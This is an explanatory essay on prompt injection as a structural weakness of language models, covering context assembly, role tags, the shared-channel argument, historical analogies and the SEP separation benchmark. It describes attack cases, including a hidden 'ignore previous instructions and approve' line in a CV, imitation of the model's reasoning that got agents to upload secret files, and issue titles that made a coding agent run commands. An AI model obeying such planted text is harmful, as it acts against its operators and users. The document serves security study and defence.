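# Shared input for instructions and data as a structural weakness of language models

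## How instructions and outside text reach a language model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single sequence of text. Prompt injection attacks exploit this. Someone with no authority over the model puts instructions in text it will read, such as a web page it has been asked to summarise, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator or user. Many security researchers think no patch can remove this weakness, because it results from the way these models take in text.

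### Tokens, prediction and attention

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname may take four or five. A small program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, which often has more than a hundred thousand entries in current models. The model receives only these numbers, in order. The whole sequence it reads before producing the next token is called the context.

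The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred rounds. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same context can lead to different replies.

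Developers first train a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Further training, on conversations and tasks, then makes a helpful answer the likely continuation of a request. This later training is why chat models follow instructions, but they still work by predicting the next token. Hugging Face, a software company that distributes openly available models, says in its documentation page *Chat templates* that all models of this type, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens".

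Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which information moves between positions in the sequence by an operation called attention. For each position the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. Attention updates the vector at a position with a weighted mix of information from that position and every earlier one. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the contributions of the positions, the mix at position i is

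zᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

where the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. To find them, the model computes a score sᵢⱼ for each pair of positions, by multiplying a "query" vector derived from position i with a "key" vector derived from position j. It then converts the scores into shares:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

A position with a high score contributes a large share of the mix. At the word "she", for example, the name of the woman mentioned two sentences before may receive much of the weight. A model performs this operation many times in parallel in each layer, and it may have dozens of layers. By the final layer, the vector at the last position therefore contains information drawn from the entire context, and the model uses that vector to predict the next token.

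The formula has no term for who wrote a token. Training can teach a model to give some text less weight, but only based on what the vectors contain. Even a token with a very low score contributes a little, because an exponential is never zero. To save computation, some models cut off positions beyond a certain distance in certain layers, regardless of who wrote the text there.

### How an application builds the context

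When someone sends a message to a chatbot, an application combines it with a good deal of other text before passing it to the model. The company or person running the application is usually called the operator. The application starts the context with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on what the model is for and how it should behave. It then adds descriptions of any tools the model may use, followed by the conversation so far and the user's latest message.

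Tools also add text to the context. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The application then runs the search or opens the file and appends the result to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that works through a task by repeating this process. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which becomes part of the context too. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the result as "a single continuous stream of tokens" that contains all of the model's input.

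Role tags are special markers that divide this stream and show whether a stretch of text comes from the system, the user, the model or a tool. In harmony, the format that OpenAI publishes for some of its models, each message begins with a start marker and the name of a role; another marker opens the text, and an end marker closes it. In one sample context, the developer tells the model to answer in riddles and lists one tool for finding the user's location and another for looking up the weather. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco. The sample ends just after a start marker and the word "assistant", and the model's reply is whatever tokens it predicts from there. Other developers use different markers. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, no common standard exists, and a model performs much worse when an application uses the wrong format.

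Developers give each role a different level of authority, called its privilege. According to Ye and colleagues, system prompts are meant to outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, not as instructions. The model's own reasoning is given special trust because its purpose is to guide what the model writes next.

The tags are also tokens. They have their own numbers in the vocabulary and pass through the same attention as every other token, so the model uses them as further evidence about what comes next. No separate mechanism enforces them, so how reliably a model follows them depends on its training.

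An application can keep outsiders from using the real tags, but it cannot stop them from imitating other sources in plain words. Ye and colleagues write, "Tags are provider-controlled; style is attacker-controlled." The tokenizer reserves certain vocabulary entries for tags, and a careful application disables those entries when it converts outside text. If an outsider types out a tag, the result is a series of ordinary tokens that spell it. But a web page can still contain a sentence claiming that the next paragraph comes from the user, or a passage written in the style of a user or of the model's own reasoning.

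They also measured how well imitation works against an agent built on OpenAI models released in 2025. The agent had to summarise a web page and had access to a file of secrets. When the page hid a fake user command to upload the file, the attack succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. When the researchers added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70 per cent, although the whole page still arrived under the tag for tool output.

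### A CV with a hidden instruction

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from recruitment in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter's system gives a language model a CV and asks it to score whether the CV meets the requirements of a job. The candidate has added hidden text to the CV, instructing the model to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

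Suppose that the application fetches the CV through a tool, and that the candidate hid the sentence by setting it in white type on a white page. The recruiter sees an ordinary document. The application, however, extracts the text and discards the colours, so the hidden sentence comes out looking like all the others. The model then receives the following, from top to bottom, as one sequence:

| Text in the context | Author | Role tag |
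|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions: score each CV against the job's requirements and recommend interview or rejection | The company that runs the software | System |
| A request to assess this candidate | The recruiter | User |
| The visible CV: degrees, past jobs, skills | The candidate | Tool |
| The hidden sentence: disregard what came before and approve | The candidate | Tool |
| A marker that opens the model's answer | The application | Assistant |

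The hidden sentence has the same tag as the rest of the CV, which is accurate because the candidate wrote both. When the model predicts the first tokens of its verdict, it draws on every row of the table. The standing instructions make an honest score more likely, but the hidden sentence makes approval more likely because it is phrased like thousands of orders the model learned to follow in training. A well-trained model may disregard the sentence or even point it out to the recruiter, but the outcome still depends on learned probabilities that the candidate has influenced.

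A conventional screening program would keep instructions and data separate. Its programmers fix the scoring rule in advance, say two points for a relevant degree and one for each year of experience, and the program applies that rule to the CV as data. A dishonest candidate can still collect undeserved points by inventing a degree or stuffing the page with keywords, but he cannot change the rule, because the computer never runs the text of his CV as part of the program. Databases offer a similar separation, which programmers use to guard against SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C writes that a language model lacks this separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'".

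### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The British programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted experiments with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI sold access to at the time. Goodside asked it to translate a text into French. The text was itself an order to ignore the request and produce a mocking phrase, and GPT-3 produced the phrase. It did so again after he added a warning to the request that the text might contain directions meant to trick it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, recognised this as a security flaw, because companies were already building products on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions and their customers' text into a single string. He wanted an interface that would accept instructions and data separately, but wrote that he had "no idea how feasible this is". He added in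 an update that one OpenAI model of the time did accept an instruction and an input as separate items, but injections in the input still worked on it.

Prompt injection now usually means text from a party without authority that makes a model act as if the text were an instruction from its operator or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application himself, and the operator is the target. Willison recorded an early case from the same week. A recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. People soon found that they could put instructions for the bot in their tweets. One tweet got the bot to recite its own instructions, and another got it to threaten the president.

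In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't use the application directly, but plants text in something the model will later fetch or process, such as a web page, an email or a CV. The victims are the people who use and run the system. For example, a job candidate can put instructions in a CV that a recruiter's software processes, despite having no account on that software and no authority to instruct it.

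In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do something it was trained not to do or its operator has forbidden. He might wrap a request for dangerous information in a fictional scenario, or ask the model to play a character without restrictions. A jailbreak defeats a limit on which instructions the model will follow. It does not need to disguise outside text as an instruction, because the user is already entitled to give instructions. The categories overlap when a user forges a message from the operator to lift a restriction, and writers classify such cases differently. Ye and colleagues count these forgeries as prompt injection and leave other jailbreaks out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean a user tricking a chatbot into embarrassing itself, whereas he had meant the mixing of trusted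 and untrusted text in one context.

### From chatbots to agents

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that reach a model through outside text it reads. Early discussion had assumed that the attacker was the user. When the paper appeared, companies had just begun to connect models to search engines, email and other services. The systems the researchers tested included Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4-based search assistant, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the assistant even when formatting made them invisible to the user.

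Greshake and colleagues described several ways such text can reach a model. An attacker can put it on a public page and use search-engine tricks to get the page retrieved, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or insert it into a passage that a user copies and pastes. They argued that when a model has access to retrieved data, having it process an untrusted document is like running a stranger's program. They said this could lead to data theft, slanted summaries, and "worms", which are injected emails that make an assistant send the same injection to others. An attacker might only need to state a goal, without spelling out the steps. In their tests, the assistant sometimes ran extra searches for evidence to support a planted claim. They demonstrated the attacks but did not report success rates, so the paper established that the attacks were possible but not how often they would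 work.

By mid-2025 Willison could list more than a dozen commercial products in which researchers had shown that planted text could extract private data, including ChatGPT, Slack, GitHub Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Most vendors responded quickly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, but the model's tendency to follow the planted text remained.

An incident at Cline, an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations, shows how tools make injected instructions more dangerous. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude to answer new "issues", the bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can file on the code-hosting site GitHub. The application copied each issue's title into the model's context, and the agent had permission to run commands. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan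 Khan (adnanthekhan), reports that he noticed the flaw later that month and tested it on a copy of the project. In every attempt, an instruction in an issue's title made the agent run a command he had chosen. He found that an attacker could go on from there to obtain the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, heard nothing for weeks, and made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day.

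Eight days later an unknown party used one of those credentials to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. Anyone who installed it during the roughly eight hours it was available also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, cites a count of roughly 4,000 downloads and a researcher's judgement that the impact was low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the altered version did not start it. The site presents Khan's route as the one the intruder took, but Khan only presumes this. He calls the issue-answering agent "the most obvious path", and he had seen signs of tampering in Cline's release process from the end of January. The exposed credential was still active because Cline had deleted the wrong one when it replaced its credentials on 9 February.

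Even with that link unproven, Khan's own test shows how much the risk has grown since 2022, when Goodside's planted sentence changed a translation. In Khan's test, a sentence planted in the title of a bug report could make the model run commands inside the system that builds a company's software, because the operator had given the model the means to do so.

Legitimate companies can also plant such text. In December 2026 a developer discovered that Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, was answering some requests from its official command-line tool with instructions for AI agents to report the user's login name and internet address, along with the agent's task and operating instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised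 to stop returning such prompts. The developer sent nothing back, and no agent is known to have complied.

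## The argument that the weakness is structural

The belief that no patch can remove prompt injection rests on an argument in several steps. The American security technologist Bruce Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, set out much of the reasoning, and others have added to it since. In full it runs:

1. Instructions and data enter a language model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing enforces a boundary between them.
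2. The model is useful because data can change what it does.
3. An attacker can phrase hostile text in endlessly many ways, while training covers only finitely many.
4. An attacker can search for a phrasing that works.
5. So nobody can eliminate injection in systems of this kind.
6. Only a different architecture could eliminate it.

This is the shared-channel argument. Its supporters offer 1 to 4 as premises and draw 5 and 6 from them.

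### How the premises work together

Role tags do not supply the missing boundary, because training only makes a model likely to respect them. Ye and colleagues point out that, as a further consequence of premise 1, a model has only its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the context to go on. If someone deletes an exchange from the context or rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, the model has no record of the original. It also has no protected copy of its instructions outside the context against which to check a suspicious passage.

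A designer can't solve this by stopping data from influencing the model, because some tasks require that influence (premise 2). An agent that has to install a program, for example, must read the installation guide on a web page and do what it says. Schneier writes that in a language model "the data affects the code", and he considers this a feature rather than a bug. He also says that these models modify themselves in response to input, but this is true only of training. Text in the context changes what the model computes without changing its weights, and the argument requires only that.

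Premise 2 assumes more than it appears to, however. Data can affect a result without affecting which operation produces it. The answer on a pocket calculator depends entirely on the numbers someone types in, yet no number can turn an addition into a multiplication. The argument therefore works only if useful tasks require data to affect the operation as well, or if nobody knows how to let data affect a language model's result without also letting it affect the operation. The installation guide task does require data to affect the operation, but translation does not, or at least not obviously.

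Premise 3 rests partly on the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible passages of 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any set of training examples. David C makes the same point against filters that block known phrases, arguing that an attacker can always reword.

Counting alone does not establish premise 3, however. A schoolchild who has practised a few hundred sums can add numbers she has never seen, and a short program can handle every possible input correctly if its rule does not depend on what the input contains. Premise 3 therefore also requires that what a model learns from examples of attacks never carries over perfectly to all other attacks. Developers report that this is true of their current models. It is harder to show that it must be true of every such model,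 though several researchers have tried to prove it.

Gaps of this kind would hardly matter if people only stumbled on them by accident, since engineers call a program reliable if it fails on one input in a million. Premise 4 is what makes them dangerous. Suppose that one attempt in a hundred succeeds and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

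which comes to about 63 per cent after 100 attempts and 95 per cent after 300. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula, while one whose failures set off an alarm does worse. David C advises operators to log failed tool calls for this reason, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works.

Software can also search for injections that work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its own browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a record of how the agent would react, including the agent's reasoning. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before choosing a final version. In one case, it planted an email containing an injection in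 a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

OpenAI keeps the agent's reasoning from outsiders, so its own attacker had an advantage that a criminal would lack. The company also used what it found to train a more resistant version of the agent. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a similar routine for Google's office software, in which staff catalogue each new attack, generate variants of it and retrain their defences on the result. Search therefore helps both sides, but it helps the attacker more, because one working phrasing is enough for an attack and the defender has to find them all.

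The step from 5 to 6 is the weakest in the argument. A different architecture might remove the shared channel and so make premise 1 false, but premises 2 to 4 would still hold wherever a trained network had to interpret untrusted text. A new architecture might therefore be necessary but not sufficient. Ye and colleagues doubt that it is even necessary. In a passage that Schneier (2026) shares in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, they predict an endless game of "whack-a-mole" unless language models achieve "genuine role perception". A model could meet that condition while still taking in everything as one sequence, if it learned to tell reliably who wrote what.

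### Three readings of "unsolvable"

People who call prompt injection unsolvable may mean any of three things, and the premises do not support them equally.

People who call the weakness structural may mean only that nobody has fixed it yet. Few people dispute this, and it needs no theoretical argument, because successful attacks keep appearing. Schneier (2025) makes the claim in the title of a post, *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*.

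They may mean that no defence will reduce the success rate of attacks to zero while models keep their present design. This is step 5, and it is the most that the four premises could establish. Even if it is true, models could still be used safely in many cases, just as banks operate with a rate of fraud that never reaches zero.

Or they may mean that the risk will never fall to a level people can reasonably accept. The premises are not enough to show this. They imply that a working phrasing exists and that a search could find it, but not how long the search would take or what the attacker would gain. Both depend on the application. A successful injection against a program that summarises restaurant reviews may lead someone to a bad dinner, whereas one against an agent with access to a company's bank account could ruin the company. David C leaves the judgement to each operator, and says that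 a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

Writers sometimes move between these meanings within a page. In their January 2026 essay *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem". In the next paragraph they say nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them, or whether a model that handles trusted commands and untrusted input in one channel could be immune. This later position is more careful and does not go as far as step 5.

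### Control tones on the telephone line

Much of the argument's appeal comes from earlier systems in which engineers mixed commands with data and regretted it. Schneier's first example is the telephone. From the 1940s, exchanges in AT&T's Bell System, which ran most of the American network, controlled long-distance calls by sending tones down the same line that carried the voices. A steady 2,600-hertz tone meant a line was free, and pairs of other tones encoded the number to call.

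Callers could make these tones too. A caller would dial a free number and then play a 2,600-hertz tone into the handset. The exchange at the far end reacted as if he had hung up. When the tone stopped, it waited for a new number, which he entered with a small tone generator called a blue box. His local exchange still recorded a free call. One hacker, John Draper, found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced the right note. Schneier writes that AT&T could change some of the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop this kind of fraud as long as commands and voices travelled by the same path.

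Telephone companies fixed the problem by moving the commands to a data connection that callers could not reach. AT&T opened the first link of its new system in May 1976, between exchanges in Madison, Wisconsin, and Chicago. Signaling System 7, the standard that Schneier credits with solving the problem, extended the same principle to networks around the world from the 1980s.

Fraud was only a small part of the motive for separating signalling from voice. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) mentions it briefly in a list of complaints about the old method. A call routed over several links could take 10 to 20 seconds to connect. The method could also convey few kinds of signal, and it needed expensive equipment at both ends of every voice line. Engineers had known about these limits for years, but the old signalling suited the electromechanical exchanges of the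 time, in which the company had invested heavily. The change became practical only when electronic exchanges were about to replace them. The telephone case supports the claim that separation works, but it also suggests that an industry may put it off for decades until it has other reasons to rebuild.

### Overflowing memory and database commands

In most computers, programs and the data they work on sit in the same memory, and both are stored as numbers. Buffer overflows exploit this. A program sets aside a stretch of memory, the buffer, for input such as a user's name. It keeps the return address nearby, which is the location where the processor should continue when the current routine ends. If the programmer forgot to check the length of the input, a long enough name runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites that address. An attacker can send a "name" that contains machine instructions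 and a new return address that points to them. When the routine ends, the processor runs the attacker's instructions.

Chip makers and operating system developers responded with non-executable memory. The system marks each region of memory as either code or data, and the processor does not run anything from a region marked as data. Microsoft added this protection to Windows in 2004. An overlong input can still overwrite the return address, but instructions inside it no longer run. Christiaan Ottow (2024), writing for the security firm Northwave, argues that the designers of language models are repeating the architectural decision that made such attacks possible.

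SQL injection works by changing the text of a command sent to a database. Programs write these commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website builds each command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor typed, with quotation marks around the visitor's part. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it closes that part early, and the database processes the rest of the entry as part of the command.

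With a parameterised query, the website sends the database a command with a gap for the visitor's text. The database works out the structure of the command before filling the gap, so the text can only be a value to store or look up, whatever characters it contains. Premise 3 does not undermine this protection, because a single rule covers infinitely many inputs without having to judge any of them.

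The fix still took a long time to spread. According to David C, researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, the attacks peaked around 2010, and they are now rare on websites. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data to such attacks in the 2010s. David C fears that companies will repeat this history by building language models into most of their applications before considering injection.

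In *Prompt Injections and a demo*, Frederik Braun infers from cases like these that engineers can often eliminate a whole class of bugs by fixing a deeper layer than the one where the bugs appear. Flaws in how C++ programs handle memory, for instance, call for a change to the language or its compiler rather than more care from each programmer. He considers whether a separate input for the system prompt does the same for language models and concludes that it doesn't, because the designer is still hoping that the statistics will favour the system prompt.

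David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database's grammar determines exactly which characters form a command, and a processor has a fixed list of instructions, so the engineers who fixed those systems knew precisely what they were separating. They could also separate it without losing anything they wanted, since honest users didn't need their voices to control a telephone exchange or their surnames to change a database query. Instructions to a language model, however, are in ordinary language, just like the data, and users often want the model to act on what it reads.

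### What the repairs left open

None of the three repairs ended attacks. Non-executable memory stops an attacker from running his own code, but he can still use code that is already there. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Hovav Shacham, 2007) introduced a way to do this called return-oriented programming. Any large program contains thousands of short runs of instructions that end with a return command, which makes the processor continue at the next address on a list in memory. An attacker who can overwrite that list can fill it with the addresses of fragments he has chosen, and the processor then runs them in order. Shacham found enough fragments in a standard Linux library to carry out any computation. Every instruction that runs belongs to the legitimate program, but the attacker's input determines what the machine does, even though it is only a list of numbers and never counts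 as code.

Some small processors have a Harvard architecture, which means they keep programs and data in physically separate memories and cannot run anything from the data side. *Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices* (2008), by Aurélien Francillon and Claude Castelluccia, describes an attack that got past this separation on a wireless sensor, even though it looks like the complete form of what step 6 calls for. They sent the sensor data packets that assembled a list of addresses in its data memory, and they used existing fragments of code, much as Shacham had. The list led the processor to a routine that installed software updates. That routine copied the attackers' program from data memory into program memory, where it stayed even after a restart. The attack worked because the sensor needed some way to move new programs from one memory to the other.

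Signaling System 7 kept callers off its control channel, but its designers assumed that everyone on the channel was a trustworthy telephone company. Commands carried no proof of who had sent them, and the network did not check whether the sender was entitled to give them. As more companies gained access, so did some people who should not have had it. In December 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl demonstrated that someone with access could locate mobile phones and intercept calls. In 2017 the operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that criminals had used the system to redirect customers' text messages in Germany. The messages contained one-time codes from banks, which the thieves used to empty accounts.

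Parameterised queries also have limits. They protect values, such as a name or a date, but usually not parts of the command itself, such as which table to search or which column to sort by. A website that lets visitors choose those parts has to build them into the command as text and check each choice against a fixed list.

These remaining attacks count against the word "eliminate" in step 6, but they do little to weaken the case for separation. A child with a whistle could defraud the old telephone network, while later attacks required access to its control channel. Return-oriented programming takes far more skill than an old-fashioned overflow, and engineers have since developed further defences against it. The closest parallel to language models is Shacham's result, in which data took control of a machine without becoming code. A model with separate inputs for instructions and data could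 face a similar attack if the data could still determine which abilities the model used.

### The confused deputy

David C proposes a different comparison, with an older idea in computer security called the confused deputy. Norm Hardy described the original case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, let its customers run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute. The compiler kept statistics on its own use, so the operators had given it permission to write files in a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could also name a file where the compiler would put some optional output. One customer named the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills.

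The problem arose because the compiler acted for two parties, the company and the customer, and used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request. The compiler worked as its programmers intended, and nothing in the customer's input ran as code. A deputy in this sense is any program that holds authority on someone's behalf. It is confused when another party gets it to misuse that authority.

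Hardy proposed that each request carry its own authority. The customer would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer could pass on a key to his own file but not a key to the billing file, because he would never have had that key. The compiler then wouldn't need to judge whether a request was proper.

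A language model with tools fits this description well. In David C's example, the recruiter's system has the recruiter's authority to recommend people for interview, and the candidate gets it to use that authority for him. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks their flaw, unlike the classic one, can't be fixed. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a distinct item with a known origin, so a programmer could attach a permission to it. When a model decides to send an email, the decision comes from the whole context at once, and nothing in the output identifies the passage that prompted it. Inside the model there is no separate request that a programmer could attach a permission to. David C therefore advises designers to assume that the model will sometimes be confused, and to use ordinary software, which doesn't rely on the model's judgement, to limit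 what the model can do.

Even those limits can fail in the way that Hardy described. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, spoke at a London security conference in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports his account of attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker, because the operator had already approved everything the agent needed to do the damage. In other cases, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent.

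Fogel, who works for the security vendor Pillar Security, traces the problem to premise 1 but does not call it permanent. He speaks of containing the damage until models and the software around them can enforce different levels of privilege. In written guidance quoted in Physea Labs' *Can prompt injection be fully prevented?*, OWASP writes that it is unclear whether any fool-proof prevention exists, because of the "stochastic influence", or element of chance, in how models work. Randomness is a weaker reason for doubt than the shared channel. An operator can remove it by making the model always choose the most probable token, but an injection that makes the wrong token the most probable will then succeed every time.

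### Whether the developers expect a solution

The companies that build the leading models accept most of the argument. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) conceded that "no model is completely immune", even after training against attacks, and set the goal of making attacks harder and more expensive. Gavish, of Google's security team for generative AI, wrote in April 2026 that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Anthropic, announcing better defences for its browser agent in November 2025, called the problem far from solved and said that even a 1 per cent attack success rate was a meaningful risk. OpenAI went furthest in a December 2025 post, which said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that the nature of the attack made firm guarantees difficult.

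All of them nevertheless reject the view that the risk can never become tolerable. Anthropic is aiming for agents that can handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk". OpenAI hopes that people will come to trust its agent as they would a competent and security-conscious colleague. These companies sell agents, so they have an interest in calling the risk manageable, just as security vendors have an interest in calling it serious. The companies' admission that no perfect fix is in sight is more credible because it runs against their own interest.

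The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, objected to OpenAI's comparison with scams. It argued that people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its model, and that the comparison makes it sound acceptable for agents to fall for tricks because humans do. Models also differ from people in that every copy has the same weights, so a phrasing that works on one user's agent will probably work on many, while a scam that fools one person may not fool the next. The shared weights also let the company correct every copy at once.

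The comparison with people still has some value, because a human worker also hears orders and attacks through the same ears. Schneier and Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the employee to hand over the contents of the till. No employee would do it, which Schneier and Raghavan credit to instinct, social experience, workplace training and a habit of stopping to think when something feels wrong. A shared channel therefore does not always make someone easy to command, but human judgement does not give complete protection either. The essay also recalls a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. People are evidence that a system with one channel can be safe enough for most work while remaining open to a determined manipulator.

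OpenAI takes this comparison further in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026). It reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering more than crude commands, and that detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist such manipulation better than a human employee. In the meantime, it recommends treating an agent like a customer-service worker who can issue refunds only up to a limit that other software enforces. Among the critics, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026). They call the usual focus on injection itself "dangerously myopic" and describe injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. Defenders can also intervene at any of the later stages, which include gaining further privileges, establishing a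 lasting presence and spreading to other systems.

A few people have argued that the problem can be solved. The online proposal *LLM keys* responds to the conjecture that prompt injection might be fundamentally unsolvable. It would reserve two special tokens, the "keys", that users cannot type, and train the model to treat text marked with them as coming from its creators. Its author mainly wanted readers to find reasons it would fail. One such reason is that role tags, which outsiders also cannot type, did not stop the imitation attacks of Ye and colleagues.

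A stronger claim came in July 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios when the model had two protective layers around it, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without these layers, some attacks succeeded. Even with them, the true success rate may still be above zero. If it were 2.3 per cent and the trials were independent, all 129 would still fail about one time in twenty.

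## What separates an instruction from data

Premise 2 of the shared-channel argument is that a language model is useful because data can change what it does. Testing this premise requires a definition of data, and the definitions researchers have proposed for language models conflict on common tasks.

### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed the first formal measure of this separation in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* They treat a language model as a function g that takes an instruction s and some data d. The output, g(s, d), assigns a probability to every possible reply. They don't specify how g works internally, so the definition covers both ordinary chat models and designs not yet built.

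They then add a probe x, an instruction that has nothing to do with the task. They compare the model's replies when the probe is in the data with its replies when the probe is among the instructions:

sep(g) = E [ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here + joins two texts, D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that keeps its inputs apart carries out the probe when it is in the instructions and only processes it when it is in the data, so its replies differ and it scores high. A model that simply joins its two inputs receives the same sequence, s + x + d, both times, so its replies cannot differ and its score is exactly 0. An ordinary chat model can score higher only because role tags mark where one input ends and the other begins.

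There are far too many possible replies to compute this score directly. Zverev and colleagues therefore wrote probes with a one-word answer, called the witness, that would rarely appear by chance. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a passage about a disappointing product launch. The probe is a question about what a group of crows is called, so the word "murder" in the reply means the model answered it. Willison, in *SEP Dataset*, picked out an item in which the task is to modernise the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* and the probe is a question about which river runs through London.

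The computable version needs only two counts. Let N be the number of items in which the witness appears when the probe is among the instructions, and let M be how many of those N items also produce the witness when the probe is in the data. Then

separation = (N − M) / N

and a second figure, utility, is N divided by the number of all items. Suppose a model takes 1,000 items, with N = 800 and M = 600. Its separation is 200/800, or 25 per cent, and its utility is 80 per cent. A weaker model with N = 300 and M = 60 has a separation of 80 per cent but a utility of only 30 per cent. It may look better at telling instructions from data only because it struggles to do two things at once, so neither figure means much without the other.

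The dataset, called SEP for "Should it be Executed or Processed?", has 9,160 items. The researchers wrote 30 tasks by hand, and GPT-4 expanded these into 300 subtasks and wrote instructions and passages for them. The researchers then combined these with 100 handwritten pairs of probe and witness, and phrased some probes more insistently than others. They placed each probe at random at the beginning or end of the text so that position would not skew the results.

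They tested nine models, using the system prompt for instructions and the user's message for data. Some of the results from 2024, with separation first and utility second, in per cent:

| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt found | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
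| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Average of the seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

Larger models did no better than smaller ones. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored well below GPT-3.5, which reached 56.6 per cent. Zverev and colleagues suspect that stronger models can do the task and answer the probe as well. A prompt that marked the data and forbade the model to follow anything in it raised GPT-4's score greatly. However, GPT-4 had written much of the test, and even with that prompt it answered hundreds of probes. Further training raised separation in every open model but usually made the model less useful. All of these models are now several generations old, and in *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) have since raised SEP scores by changing how a model represents data.

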